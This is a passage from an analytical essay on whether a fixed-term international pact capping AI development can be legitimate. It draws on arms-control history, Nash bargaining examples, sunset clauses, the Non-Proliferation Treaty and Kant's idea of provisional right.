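START took effect in December 1994 and expired in December 2009. New START took effect only in February 2011, so for fourteen months no treaty gave Russia or the United States the right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces. The day before START expired, their presidents promised to keep working in its spirit, and neither country used the gap to build up its arsenal. Both expected a new treaty soon, and an arms race would have put it at risk, which is roughly the situation Benoît and Krishna described.

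New START is the closest match to the fixed-term pact. According to The Kyiv Independent, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its text allowed only one extension, so once the two governments used it in February 2021, they knew the treaty would end on 5 February 2026.

Russia suspended its participation two years later, in February 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American compliance report for 2024, which judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. Compliance had declined, since the inspections had stopped, but neither side raced to build up. The war in Ukraine explains the suspension better than the treaty's approaching end date does. Russia may have found a treaty with three years left easier to give up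 than one with thirteen, but a single case isn't enough to tell.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after it expired. President Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. An American official had meanwhile pointed out that the United States had spare nuclear capacity it could deploy.

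In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Putin met President Xi of China in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) said there were still no negotiations on new limits by December, and blamed Trump for turning down Putin's offer.

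Lavrov's promise resembles the one both governments made in 1977, but this time only one has made it, and neither can inspect the other. His promise has no end date, so neither side can reason backward from a final year. But restraint with an uncertain end depends on a good chance of lasting, which his promise lacks.

None of these four treaties came close to unravelling from the first day. But nuclear powers that can already destroy each other gain little from a few hundred extra warheads, so they may not have been very tempted to defect. A state that raced alone in AI might gain much more. The battleship treaty is the better comparison in this respect, because battleships were still thought to decide wars.

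For the first few years of the fixed-term pact, A's government can probably tell the AI company honestly that its competitors in B face the same limit and have reason to keep to it. By the fifth year, the government needs further grounds for saying this, such as inspectors who would quickly notice a breach, or talks on a successor agreement that B would not want to spoil.

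## Terms that are fair only for the present balance of power

Talks on a successor agreement would also reopen the question of who gets what. B will probably be stronger in year five than it was when it signed, so it will ask for more. If B gets more merely because it has become stronger, the first terms may have been no fairer than the second, since both may reflect only the balance of power when they were agreed.

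### Fair process, fair terms and duress

People who call a deal unfair may be complaining about how the parties reached it, about what each of them gets, or about a threat that made one of them sign. One of these complaints can be justified when another is not. A divorcing couple who toss a coin for the whole house have used a fair process, but the loser ends up with nowhere to live. A gunman who forces a homeowner to sell at the market price has paid a fair price, but the homeowner sold under duress.

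A weak bargaining position is different from duress. A plumber who charges triple to fix a burst pipe at midnight may be greedy, but he didn't burst the pipe or threaten the householder. B is in the householder's position if A leads because of better research. The case is less clear if B is behind because A stopped selling it chips. A may have been entitled to stop, but it can't treat B's weakness as something it had no part in causing.

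Treaty law defines duress narrowly. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. When governments negotiated the Convention in the late 1960s, a group of mostly developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments objected, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. An AI pact obtained by threatening to cut off trade would therefore probably be legally valid.

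### Dividing ten units

Suppose the pact is worth 10 units a year to A and B together. The units stand for everything they have to divide, such as the benefits of a slower race and the amount of compute each may use. State C isn't part of the talks, so the total doesn't include its losses. Without a deal, A would get 4 units and B would get 2 (their fallbacks), because A is ahead. A deal therefore adds 4 units to the 6 they would have had anyway.

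The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He assumed that the parties waste nothing, that parties in identical positions get identical shares, that the scale used to measure each party's gains does not affect the outcome, and that removing options they would not have chosen does not affect it either. The only rule that satisfies all four assumptions picks the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

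If A gets *x*, it gains *x* − 4. B gets 10 − *x* and gains 8 − *x*. The product (*x* − 4)(8 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 6, so A gets 6 and B gets 4. Each gains 2, and the product is 4. An even split or a split of 7 to 3 would give a product of only 3. In a simple case like this, the rule gives each side its fallback plus half of what the deal adds.

Now suppose B overtakes A, so that A's fallback is 2 and B's is 4. The same rule gives A 4 and B 6. Under the old terms, B would get 4 units whether it stayed or left, and A would take everything the pact adds. So anyone who thinks the rule is fair can't think either division is permanently fair.

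It's debatable whether the rule is fair. Both sides gain equally from cooperating, but they start from fallbacks that may be undeserved. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* describes a textbook version in which an arbitrator divides the gains in a way that "fairly" reflects each side's bargaining strength, which leaves open whether strength should count. Rawls thought it should not, writing in *A Theory of Justice* that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

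An extreme case supports Rawls. If A pulled so far ahead that its fallback was 8 and B's was zero, Nash's rule would give A 9 units and B 1. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* tries to meet Rawls's objection by treating the fallbacks as rights and choosing them so that both sides have equal bargaining power, which would give A and B 5 units each. In the original example, A would still gain by signing, since it could get only 4 on its own. But if A could get 6 on its own, it would turn down an even split, however fair, so states can agree on terms that ignore the balance of power only while the leader still gains from them.

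### How long the terms stay fair

Suppose that the balance shifts gradually over the five years of the pact.

| Year | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's share under Nash's rule | B's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If A and B revise the terms every year, each gets 25 units over five years. If they fix the first year's terms for all five years, A gets 30 and B gets 20. Without a deal, each would get 15, so B might still sign the fixed terms, even though it would gain 5 units and A would gain 15.

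A could reply that B knew what it was signing. Someone who buys fire insurance can't ask for the premium back because the house didn't burn down. This reply works if the shift in power was a surprise, because B accepted a risk that could have gone either way. It is weak here because both governments expected B to catch up. By Nash's rule, a split of 6 to 4 was fair for the first year but not for all five, even when the agreement was signed.

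An end date or a review clause can therefore keep a pact fair by making the terms last no longer than the balance of power they reflect. The two sides could instead agree on 5 units each for all five years. Each would then get more than its fallback in every year, and the same total as under annual reviews. This suits a shift that both sides can predict, but a review is safer if neither knows how fast B will catch up.

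Neither solution helps if A obtained the terms by a threat. A landlord who turns off the heating until his tenant agrees to pay an extra hundred pounds has wronged her even if the increase lasts only a month. The short term makes her loss smaller, but it does not give her a reason to accept it.

A review can also fail because the pact has kept the balance of power from changing. Suppose the cap stops B from catching up. At the review, the fallbacks are still 4 and 2, so the same rule gives the same 6 to 4 split. To correct for this, the parties would have to estimate how strong B would have been without the pact, and they would surely disagree.

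B has some reason to fear this. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes a belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage over China, and criticizes that belief as hubristic. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A pact that held China back would let American companies slow down for longer without losing their lead, but China would bear the burden of their caution. The cap could avoid this by leaving B room to grow, as it does in the running example.

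### Acting before the balance shifts

If A expects every review to move the terms towards B, it may prefer to use its lead now. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell worked out when a declining side would do this. He was mainly concerned with war, but he applied the same reasoning to coups and to officials who entrench a policy so that their successors can't undo it.

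Suppose A could secure its 4 units a year permanently by refusing the pact and racing at full speed today, which would leave B with 2. If A waits, B's fallback will rise from 2 units to 7. B will then insist on at least 7, so A can expect 3 at most. Both would prefer a lasting deal that gave them 5 each. But B can't prove today that it will settle for 5 when it could get 7 on its own, so A races.

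Under Powell's condition, bargaining breaks down when the rising side's power grows by more in one period than the two sides save by agreeing. Here B's fallback grows by 5 and agreement saves 4. In the original example B's fallback grows by only 2, so A doesn't need to act early even if the whole shift happens all at once.

Concessions can themselves shift power, as they might have in disputes over Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Compute is similar, because a larger allowance this year makes B a stronger bargainer next year. Powell builds on Fearon's result that such concessions need not lead to war if each one is small and changes the balance only slightly. A sudden jump is more dangerous, but in Powell's version only a large one makes war certain. If war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, the rising state's chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage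 points. For the AI pact, this favours small yearly adjustments over one large correction at the end.

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. AI could produce an exception if AI systems became good enough to speed up the development of their successors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that this could quickly give one state a decisive advantage, and that states have fought preventive wars over such fears before. They also give reasons a state might not attack: its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Still, they think a government might take the risk if it could see its rival's systems improving that fast.

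The follower may also want to act early. Bauschard points out that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out. So a pact that narrowed the gap slowly might reassure the follower but worry the leader.

Acting early may not solve A's problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that Powell's type of explanation doesn't specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem that caused it. If A destroyed B's data centres, for example, B would presumably rebuild them, and A would soon face the same choice again. Racing also secures A's 4 units only if A can control what it builds. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if a race to superintelligence risks war or loss of control, the United States and China would each prefer that neither builds it. That weakens A's motive to race, but A still has to trust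 B. Katzke and Futerman think no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

### Whether bargaining can confer legitimacy

Some theorists want bargaining to explain both how the parties divide the benefits of a political order and why people should accept its authority. The political theorist Enzo Rossi argues that bargaining can't justify that authority without moral premises that realists reject.

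Rossi (2010), in *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy*, considers a modus vivendi as the outcome of almost unrestricted bargaining. He quotes the philosopher Gerald Gaus's definition, in which each side's share depends crucially on relative power, and each side complies only while it thinks pursuing a better deal isn't worth the effort. People usually think that consent creates authority only when it is free. But if the parties only need to reach a stable agreement, it makes little difference whether some of them agreed at gunpoint or because of propaganda.

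Rossi argues that a ban on coercion, the obvious repair, would have to protect people's freedom in the future as well as today, and that this takes moral commitments about as demanding as Rawls's. Otherwise, someone who calls a regime legitimate because it is a modus vivendi will have no grounds to object when power shifts and the bargain becomes oppressive. Rossi thinks legitimacy should be "immune from contingent shifts in political leverage". Nash's rule fails this requirement, since it goes from a 6–4 to a 9–1 split without any change of principle.

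In a later paper, *Consensus, compromise, justice and legitimacy*, Rossi (2013) asks whether compromise could do better. Rossi says that people reach a consensus when they endorse the terms, or at least the process that led to them. They reach a compromise when they are genuinely willing to comply because the terms are the best they can get for now. The same terms can be a consensus or a compromise, depending on why people accept them.

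Rossi reads Williams's basic legitimation demand as relying on compromise, since it requires only acceptability, not full moral endorsement. But Williams thought only a liberal order is acceptable in modern societies. If people there accept only what they can endorse on liberal grounds, as Rossi suspects, then compromise requires the consensus it was meant to replace, which moral disagreement makes unattainable. In a society without this liberal culture, it isn't obvious that agreement would confer authority.

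Rossi's argument about compromise is not very convincing for treaties. It depends on a claim about Western political culture that he treats as uncertain, and governments regularly sign treaties with rivals whose principles they despise. His argument about bargaining is harder to answer, because treaties do follow the balance of power.

The best realist reply is to give up the idea that authority comes from agreement. Rossi's example is the philosopher David Hume, who based legitimacy on a description of how human societies work, not on consent. Rossi allows that the peace and stability a modus vivendi brings might justify it, although consent would then play no part in the justification. On this view, the AI company should obey the cap because the cap reduces a serious danger. The signatures matter because they make it likely that B will obey the cap too.

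This reply doesn't determine which terms to choose, because a 6–4 split and a 4–6 split might reduce the danger equally well. The parties can choose between them by bargaining. People already have reason to accept either arrangement, so its authority doesn't have to come from the bargaining alone. Rossi's worry about future shifts in power also matters less for a pact that ends in five years. Nobody claims that its terms will suit a later balance of power, and the parties will have to justify new terms when it expires.

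But a 9–1 split might also reduce the danger, and realists need a reason to reject it. Horton excludes arrangements that rest on serious threats, but A's lead might produce this split without any threat. Williams's point that "We won" is not a justification helps more, because A could cite only its superior strength to justify the ninth unit. Critics may be right that this is a moral premise, but it is a much thinner one than Rawls's.

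### A deal reached under threat

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, October 2026) shows how these problems could arise in practice. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal, one that deliberately slows AI progress, if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

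The United States is no more willing to come second. In September 2026 its Treasury secretary warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If Goldstein and Salib are right about China, an end date could make a deal easier to reach, because a country that would refuse second place permanently might accept it for five years. But the end date will help only if the deal leaves the country in second place a real chance to catch up.

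Threats also change the terms. A could hold B back by restricting trade with it. If B would lose 2 units a year from this and A would lose 1, the fallbacks become 3 for A and 0 for B. Nash's rule then gives A 6.5 units and B 3.5, so A gains half a unit without carrying out the threat.

B can make threats too. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has withheld shipments of critical minerals and magnets and has become less dependent on the American market. Suppose B threatens to withhold minerals, which would cost A 2 units and B 1. The fallbacks are now 1 for A and −1 for B, and the split returns to 6 to 4. The two threats cancel out in the split, but a failure to agree would now leave the two sides with a combined 0 units instead of 6. And if B's dependence on A's trade keeps falling, any advantage A gets from its threat will also suit only the present balance of power.

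Whether such a deal would pass Williams's test depends on what B's government could tell the companies it regulates. It could say that A would otherwise have cut off trade, which explains why the government gave in but gives the companies no reason to respect the cap if the threat fades. It might also be able to say that the cap reduces a danger to people in B, and that A's companies face a cap too. Those reasons don't depend on the threat. B's acceptance may count for little under the critical theory principle, because A's pressure helped to produce it, but the cap could still be acceptable to people in B.

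At a minimum, B should do better under the pact than it would have done with neither the pact nor the threat. In the example, B gets 3.5 units, more than its original fallback of 2. But suppose A could reduce B's fallback by 5 units, to −3, without losing anything itself. The rule would then give A 8.5 units and B 1.5. B would sign, but it would have been better off if A had left it alone, and its government could justify the pact to its people only by pointing to the threat.

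Even a deal that meets this requirement may be partly illegitimate. When B gets 3.5 units instead of 4, it has good reason to accept a cap, but only A's power explains the missing half unit. On Williams's view that legitimacy comes in degrees, the pact probably has authority but would have more without the threat. A could avoid the problem by using the threat only to start talks, then offering B the terms it would have offered without the threat, but B would find it hard to check that A had done so.

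It can also be hard to tell a threat from an offer. Margalit's test of coercion compares the other side's options with those it had before, so the answer depends on what counts as "before". Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that in 2025 the two countries rapidly escalated trade and technology restrictions and then negotiated to roll them back. If A imposes restrictions in March and in June offers to lift them in return for B's signature, A can call this an offer. B could reasonably say that the comparison should start in February, before the restrictions.

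For the threat to work, A must also promise to keep trade open if B signs. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as divided between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and compute. If A enforced its controls whatever B did, B would gain nothing by signing. Even under a transactional approach, A could make the same threat again a year later and demand more. B would therefore want the pact to guarantee a level of trade for as long as the cap lasts and to allow cuts only as pre-agreed penalties for cheating.

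## Agreements whose purpose is to buy time

Whatever A and B decide about trade, each government still has to tell its people what the cap is for. The most likely answer is that it buys time. Researchers don't yet know how to ensure that an AI much more capable than its makers would do what its makers want, and a few years' delay might let them find out. For example, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes pausing AI research to "buy time" and then negotiating an international slowdown.

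Doctors reason in a similar way when they put a patient with a head injury into an induced coma, which doesn't repair the injury but limits the damage while the swelling goes down. The patient's family wouldn't object to the coma being temporary, but they would object if the doctors stopped caring for the patient once it began.

### The argument and who could check it

For the fixed-term pact, the argument runs as follows:

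1. Without the pact, a grave danger is likely.
2. The pact delays the danger, or reduces it while the pact lasts.
3. People will use the delay to reduce the danger that comes afterwards.
4. The pact's burdens are bearable, and those under it share them fairly.
5. So those under the pact have reason to accept its authority, although it will end.

The first three premises are predictions. The fourth is partly a prediction about burdens and partly a judgement about how much it is reasonable to ask of people.

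Nobody can check the first premise directly while the pact is working. Engineers who close a bridge never find out whether it would have collapsed, but they can still inspect it for cracks. Researchers can likewise test existing AI systems for warning signs. Harm from systems already in use is another clue, but Finke regards an absence of incidents as only weak evidence of safety. He adds that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose.

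The second premise is easier to check. Inspectors can count chips and look for large training runs, and independent testers can measure whether new systems are improving more slowly.

Spending on safety research is easy to measure, but it's hard to tell whether the research has worked. Finke describes a test in which developers gave people incentives to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours, nobody had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. An expert council that had seen only the first result might have lifted the cap.

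The AI company, the patient waiting for a drug and the people of State C know best how the cap burdens them. They also have a motive to exaggerate, so someone else would have to compare their claims.

### A numerical example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent a year while A and B race and 1 percent a year while they keep to the cap. With no pact, the chance of getting through ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A five-year pact followed by five years of racing raises it to 0.99⁵ × 0.95⁵, or about 74 percent. If researchers use the first five years to cut the later risk to 2 percent a year, the chance rises to 0.99⁵ × 0.98⁵, or about 86 percent.

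| | Chance of no catastrophe in 10 years | Chance of no catastrophe in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No pact | 60% | 36% |
| Five-year pact, no progress on safety | 74% | 44% |
| Five-year pact, later risk cut to 2% a year | 86% | 70% |

Over ten years, the pact adds 14 percentage points even if nobody makes any progress, and progress adds another 12. Over twenty years, the pact adds only 8 points without progress, and progress adds another 26. How people use the five years therefore matters more over twenty years than over ten.

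Now suppose instead that the danger comes all at once, with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe whenever someone first builds superintelligence. If the pact delays that day from year three to year eight and researchers learn nothing in the meantime, everyone gets five more years first, which is worth a lot to a woman of eighty, but the risk is still 30 percent. If the researchers cut the risk to 10 percent, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 70 percent to 90 percent.

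The danger is probably a mixture. Terrorists or criminals might misuse AI in any year, while the risk of losing control of a superintelligence may depend mostly on how much its builders understand when they build it. A government that defends the cap by citing loss of control therefore relies much more on the third premise than one that cites misuse.

This makes the pact unlike most rules. A speed limit is justified if it slows drivers down, whatever they do afterward. Suppose that by year three A's government has spent nothing on safety research, and the AI company asks why it should still obey the cap. The minister can reply that the cap is still keeping the risk down if the danger is yearly, but if the danger is a one-off, she can say only that the cap is postponing it. The cap could then lose much of its legitimacy halfway through the term, even though both sides were still obeying it.

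### Kant's provisional right

Immanuel Kant gave an older account of authority that is valid during the transition to something better, starting with property. If someone owns a field, other people have a duty to keep off it, and Kant thought nobody could impose such a duty on others on their own authority. Full ownership therefore requires a public authority that protects everyone's property alike. But people need food before a just state exists, so Kant allowed that someone who farms a field in the meantime can have a provisional right to it, held in anticipation of a just legal order and in preparation for one.

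The political theorist Elisabeth Ellis thinks this idea is central to Kant's politics. Ellis (2006) argues in *Citizenship and Property Rights* that every existing state falls short of its own principles, so in practice all politics has to follow a rule of provisional right. She gives the general rule as "always leave open the possibility of entering into a rightful condition". Messina likewise reads Kant in *Political Obligations and Provisional Rights* as holding that property and similar rights are never more than provisional in our world.

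In *Perpetual Peace*, his 1795 essay on how to end war, Kant sorted the wrongs that states commit by whether they make a future peace impossible. States must immediately stop using assassins and stop signing peace treaties while secretly preparing for war, because such methods destroy the trust that peace would need. They should also give up standing armies and stop borrowing money for military adventures, but they may do so gradually. Ellis insists that this permission to delay is not "a temporary free pass for wrongdoing".

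The rule gives A and B a reason to accept the cap, since an AI that nobody could control might permanently prevent any better arrangement. It also limits what they may do under the pact. If B is bribing inspectors, it must stop immediately, but if B has more chips than the two sides would ideally allow, it can reduce the number over several years. C's exclusion from the talks might be tolerable at first, provided A and B are taking steps to end it.

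An end date counts in favour of a pact meant to buy time. Kant thought that authorities wrong later generations by trying to fix moral rules for them. But he was looking for a lasting peace, and he would probably have called a five-year cap a truce. He also had a goal, a republic under the rule of law, whereas A may want to resume AI development once it is safe and B may want nobody ever to build superintelligence. A five-year pact keeps both options open, which may be all the rule requires.

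Letting rulers appeal to a better future is dangerous because they can always say that it hasn't arrived yet. Ellis's reading of Kant provides a partial safeguard. She says that his case for respecting existing property during a political transition rests on the factual claim that doing so serves everyone's interest in a stable order. That claim could be false in some times and places. If the pact's authority rests on a claim that the delay is leading toward that better future, people can likewise check whether it is.

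### Preparing to race and wasting the time

B might use the five years to prepare to race without breaking the cap, much as navies designed new battleships before the Washington Naval Treaty expired. In the yearly-risk example, these preparations would have to raise the later risk from 5 percent a year to almost 9 percent before the pact left people worse off over ten years than no pact. So the argument can hold even if B prepares a fair amount. It is weaker if the danger is a one-off, because then any preparation that makes the final race more reckless makes a catastrophe more likely, with no years of lower risk to offset it.

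Inspectors would struggle to tell preparation from safety research. Both need skilled people and access to powerful systems, and learning more about how a system works may help its makers improve it.

The two sides could also waste the time even if neither plans to race. The cap may encourage this, because when companies can't use more compute, better algorithms become more valuable to them, and they will be tempted to put their best researchers on algorithms instead of safety. A government that defends the cap as a way to buy time therefore has to do more than enforce it. For example, it could pay for safety research, or let companies train systems up to the limit only if they help fund it.

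The cap could also slow safety research if the dangers appear only in systems larger than the cap allows. Finke suggests that a first period under the limits would give the parties evidence about how the limits affect such research. If the effect was bad, they would have a reason to change the cap before the five years were up.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

People who accept a temporary cap may also worry that it will never end. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning each generation may use the land but not load it with debts for its successors. From mortality tables he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19. He concluded that every law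 and constitution naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer "is an act of force, and not of right".

*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Madison's reply that the living also inherit improvements made by the dead and owe something in return. One could similarly argue that the next generation would owe something for an AI pact that kept it alive. But the pact's five years are well short of Jefferson's nineteen, and nearly everyone who was an adult when A and B signed will still be alive when it expires.

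Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law is no substitute for an end date. He wrote that the people can't all assemble, their representatives are unequal and sometimes corrupt, and factions take over public councils. A bad law can therefore survive although most people want it gone. An end date means that the law's supporters have to act to keep it, rather than its opponents having to act to remove it.

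The AI pact would soon acquire supporters with an interest in keeping it. Inspectors would want to keep their jobs, and a company that was ahead when the cap began might like a rule that stops its rivals from outspending it. Finke expects that some actors might spend money to keep an agreement in place even after AI development had become safe.

### Whether sunset clauses lead to real review

Legislators put Jefferson's idea into practice through sunset clauses, which give a law an expiry date unless the legislature renews it. Their record is discouraging, at least for emergency laws. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) calls them "remarkably ineffective". The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had 16 sections due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed the Act several times after very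 limited evaluation. The paper also cites an international study by John Finn, who concluded that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire. An end date can even help a harsh law pass, because doubtful legislators expect a second chance to object.

In Britain, few members of Parliament took that chance. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, only 13 attended the first debate, in 2006, on renewing the law behind control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. Ten years later, a committee spent 32 minutes on whether the law that had replaced it should continue for another five years. One member complained that nobody had told the committee how well the measures had worked.

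Renewal doesn't prove that a sunset clause has failed. *Sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws* (PSA Parliaments, 2016) points out that the powers may be worth keeping, and that the clause is also meant to make Parliament debate them. Systematic evidence is scarce too, as Bar-Siman-Tov noted in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (2017).

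Australia has one of the longest-running examples. In 2003 its parliament gave the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, powers to make people answer questions under threat of prison. The powers were due to expire after three years but will now last at least 26. A parliamentary committee warned in 2005 that such powers "should not be seen as a permanent part" of Australian law, and recommended extending them for five years. The government chose ten, according to a history by the committee's successor, the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security. More extensions followed, and in 2025 the government proposed to make the powers permanent. It dropped the plan after public opposition, but in August 2026 parliament widened the powers and extended them for three more years, as Sydney Criminal Lawyers reported in *ASIO's "Police State" Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded*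 (2026).

The reviews did help to end ASIO's related power to detain people for questioning. In 2018 the parliamentary committee found that ASIO did not need the power, as two independent reviewers had already said, and parliament abolished it in 2020, though it also lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) had predicted that the next expiry date and review would probably have no meaningful impact. Molloy and colleagues conclude that sunset clauses can work if legislators draft them well and attach a serious review, for instance by an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature.

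The fixed-term pact has a protection that these laws lacked, because A and B must both agree to renew it. But A's powers to inspect data centres and seize chips would come from its own laws, which it could keep after the pact expired. The company should therefore ask for an end date in A's laws as well as in the pact.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty after 1995

A treaty with many members can become permanent over the objections of some. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. For countries that accepted this unequal arrangement because they expected disarmament to follow, the treaty was partly a way to buy time.

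*The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes how the treaty lost its end date. Its text called for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of members would extend it either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Many countries without nuclear weapons were disappointed with the lack of progress on disarmament and feared that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever. The end date gave them some leverage, since the nuclear powers badly wanted the treaty to continue.

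They gave up that leverage in exchange for a package of promises. Indonesia and South Africa proposed tying the extension to stronger reviews every five years and to a set of disarmament goals, which came to include a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. Arab states also obtained a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability". The conference adopted the package without a vote.

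The permanence has held up better than the accountability. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China, have not done so. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen by more than half since 1995, though mainly because of decisions and agreements by the United States and Russia, whose last treaty limits have now lapsed. Kimball (2026) judges in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five nuclear powers can credibly claim to be meeting its duty to disarm.

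In May 2026 the NPT review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third consecutive time. Its president called this "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). An early draft had stated that indefinite extension did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists this among the passages that negotiators later removed or weakened. A dispute about Iran also contributed to the failure, so the 1995 bargain is not solely to blame.

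The treaty probably still has authority over countries without nuclear weapons, because they are safer if their neighbours don't have any and they have no better treaty to switch to. But the part of its justification that depended on disarmament has weakened since 1995, and those countries no longer have an expiry date to bargain with. They could have insisted on a series of fixed periods, which the text allowed. If State C wins a say in whether to renew the chip rule, it should be wary of trading it for promises about future supplies.

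### Ending late and ending early

Suppose B leaves the pact after two years, and researchers have made no progress. With the yearly risks in the example, the chance of getting through ten years falls from 74 percent to 65 percent. If A's minister had good reason in the first year to think that the pact would last, her enforcement of the cap was legitimate then, and B's departure doesn't change that, though the company may feel that it gave up two years of profit for very little.

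Suppose A's government told the company that the limit would last five years, but is still seizing chips in year seven. Each seizure is a new use of power and needs a justification. The original justification no longer applies, because the end date was part of what made the burden acceptable. So keeping the limit past its promised end is usually worse for legitimacy than ending it early. For safety, ending early may be worse, since most people would rather live under a cap that lasts too long than die in a catastrophe that a longer cap would have prevented.

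A government can legitimately end an agreement later than planned by giving people a new justification they can accept. The 1995 extension did fairly well by this standard, since the members used the procedure they had agreed to and bargained over the terms. A government does badly if it does nothing until the date has passed and then carries on as before.

A pact might impose a five-year cap to buy time for safety research. If researchers make no progress, the case for renewal is strongest, because letting the cap expire may waste everything people gave up for it. Governments that neglected the research would then have the best excuse for keeping their powers. An automatic expiry guards against this, but it could also restart the race by accident, for instance if an election delayed the renewal talks by a few months. The parties could allow one short extension to finish the talks, and make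 any longer renewal depend on a public report by independent reviewers on what each government did during the first five years.

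## Agreeing in good faith while expecting the agreement to be abandoned

An automatic expiry protects people from governments that would keep a cap for too long. A government can also leave the agreement too early, and it may already expect to when it signs. Whether such a government is signing in good faith depends on exactly what it expects.

Suppose three people each promise a neighbour to feed his cat throughout August. Anna has already booked a holiday from the 15th. Ben means to keep his promise, but he has given up on most of the chores he has taken on. Carla also means to keep hers, but the neighbour has promised to water her garden in September in return, and she doubts he will.

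Anna intends to stop, so her promise is a lie. Carla only predicts that someone else will fail, which doesn't make her insincere, because she has promised nothing about his behaviour. Ben predicts his own failure, and it's hard to say whether he may promise at all.

In the secret-exit pact, B is in Anna's position. If the ambassador who signs doesn't know about the plan, he isn't lying, but his government still is. In the expected-exit pact, A is in Carla's position, since it means to keep to the cap and expects B to leave. A can sign sincerely, as long as its minister doesn't tell the AI company that B is certain to stay. B's position in the expected-exit pact is less clear. It may be like Ben's, or like Anna's if she had told the neighbour about her holiday.

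### Promising against the evidence

The philosopher Berislav Marušić wrote about people like Ben in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), and he explains the problem in an interview with Richard Marshall, *evidence agency and bad faith*. If Ben believes what his record suggests, he can't sincerely say that he will feed the cat all month, but if he believes that he will, he seems to be ignoring the evidence. Either way, he may mislead the neighbour.

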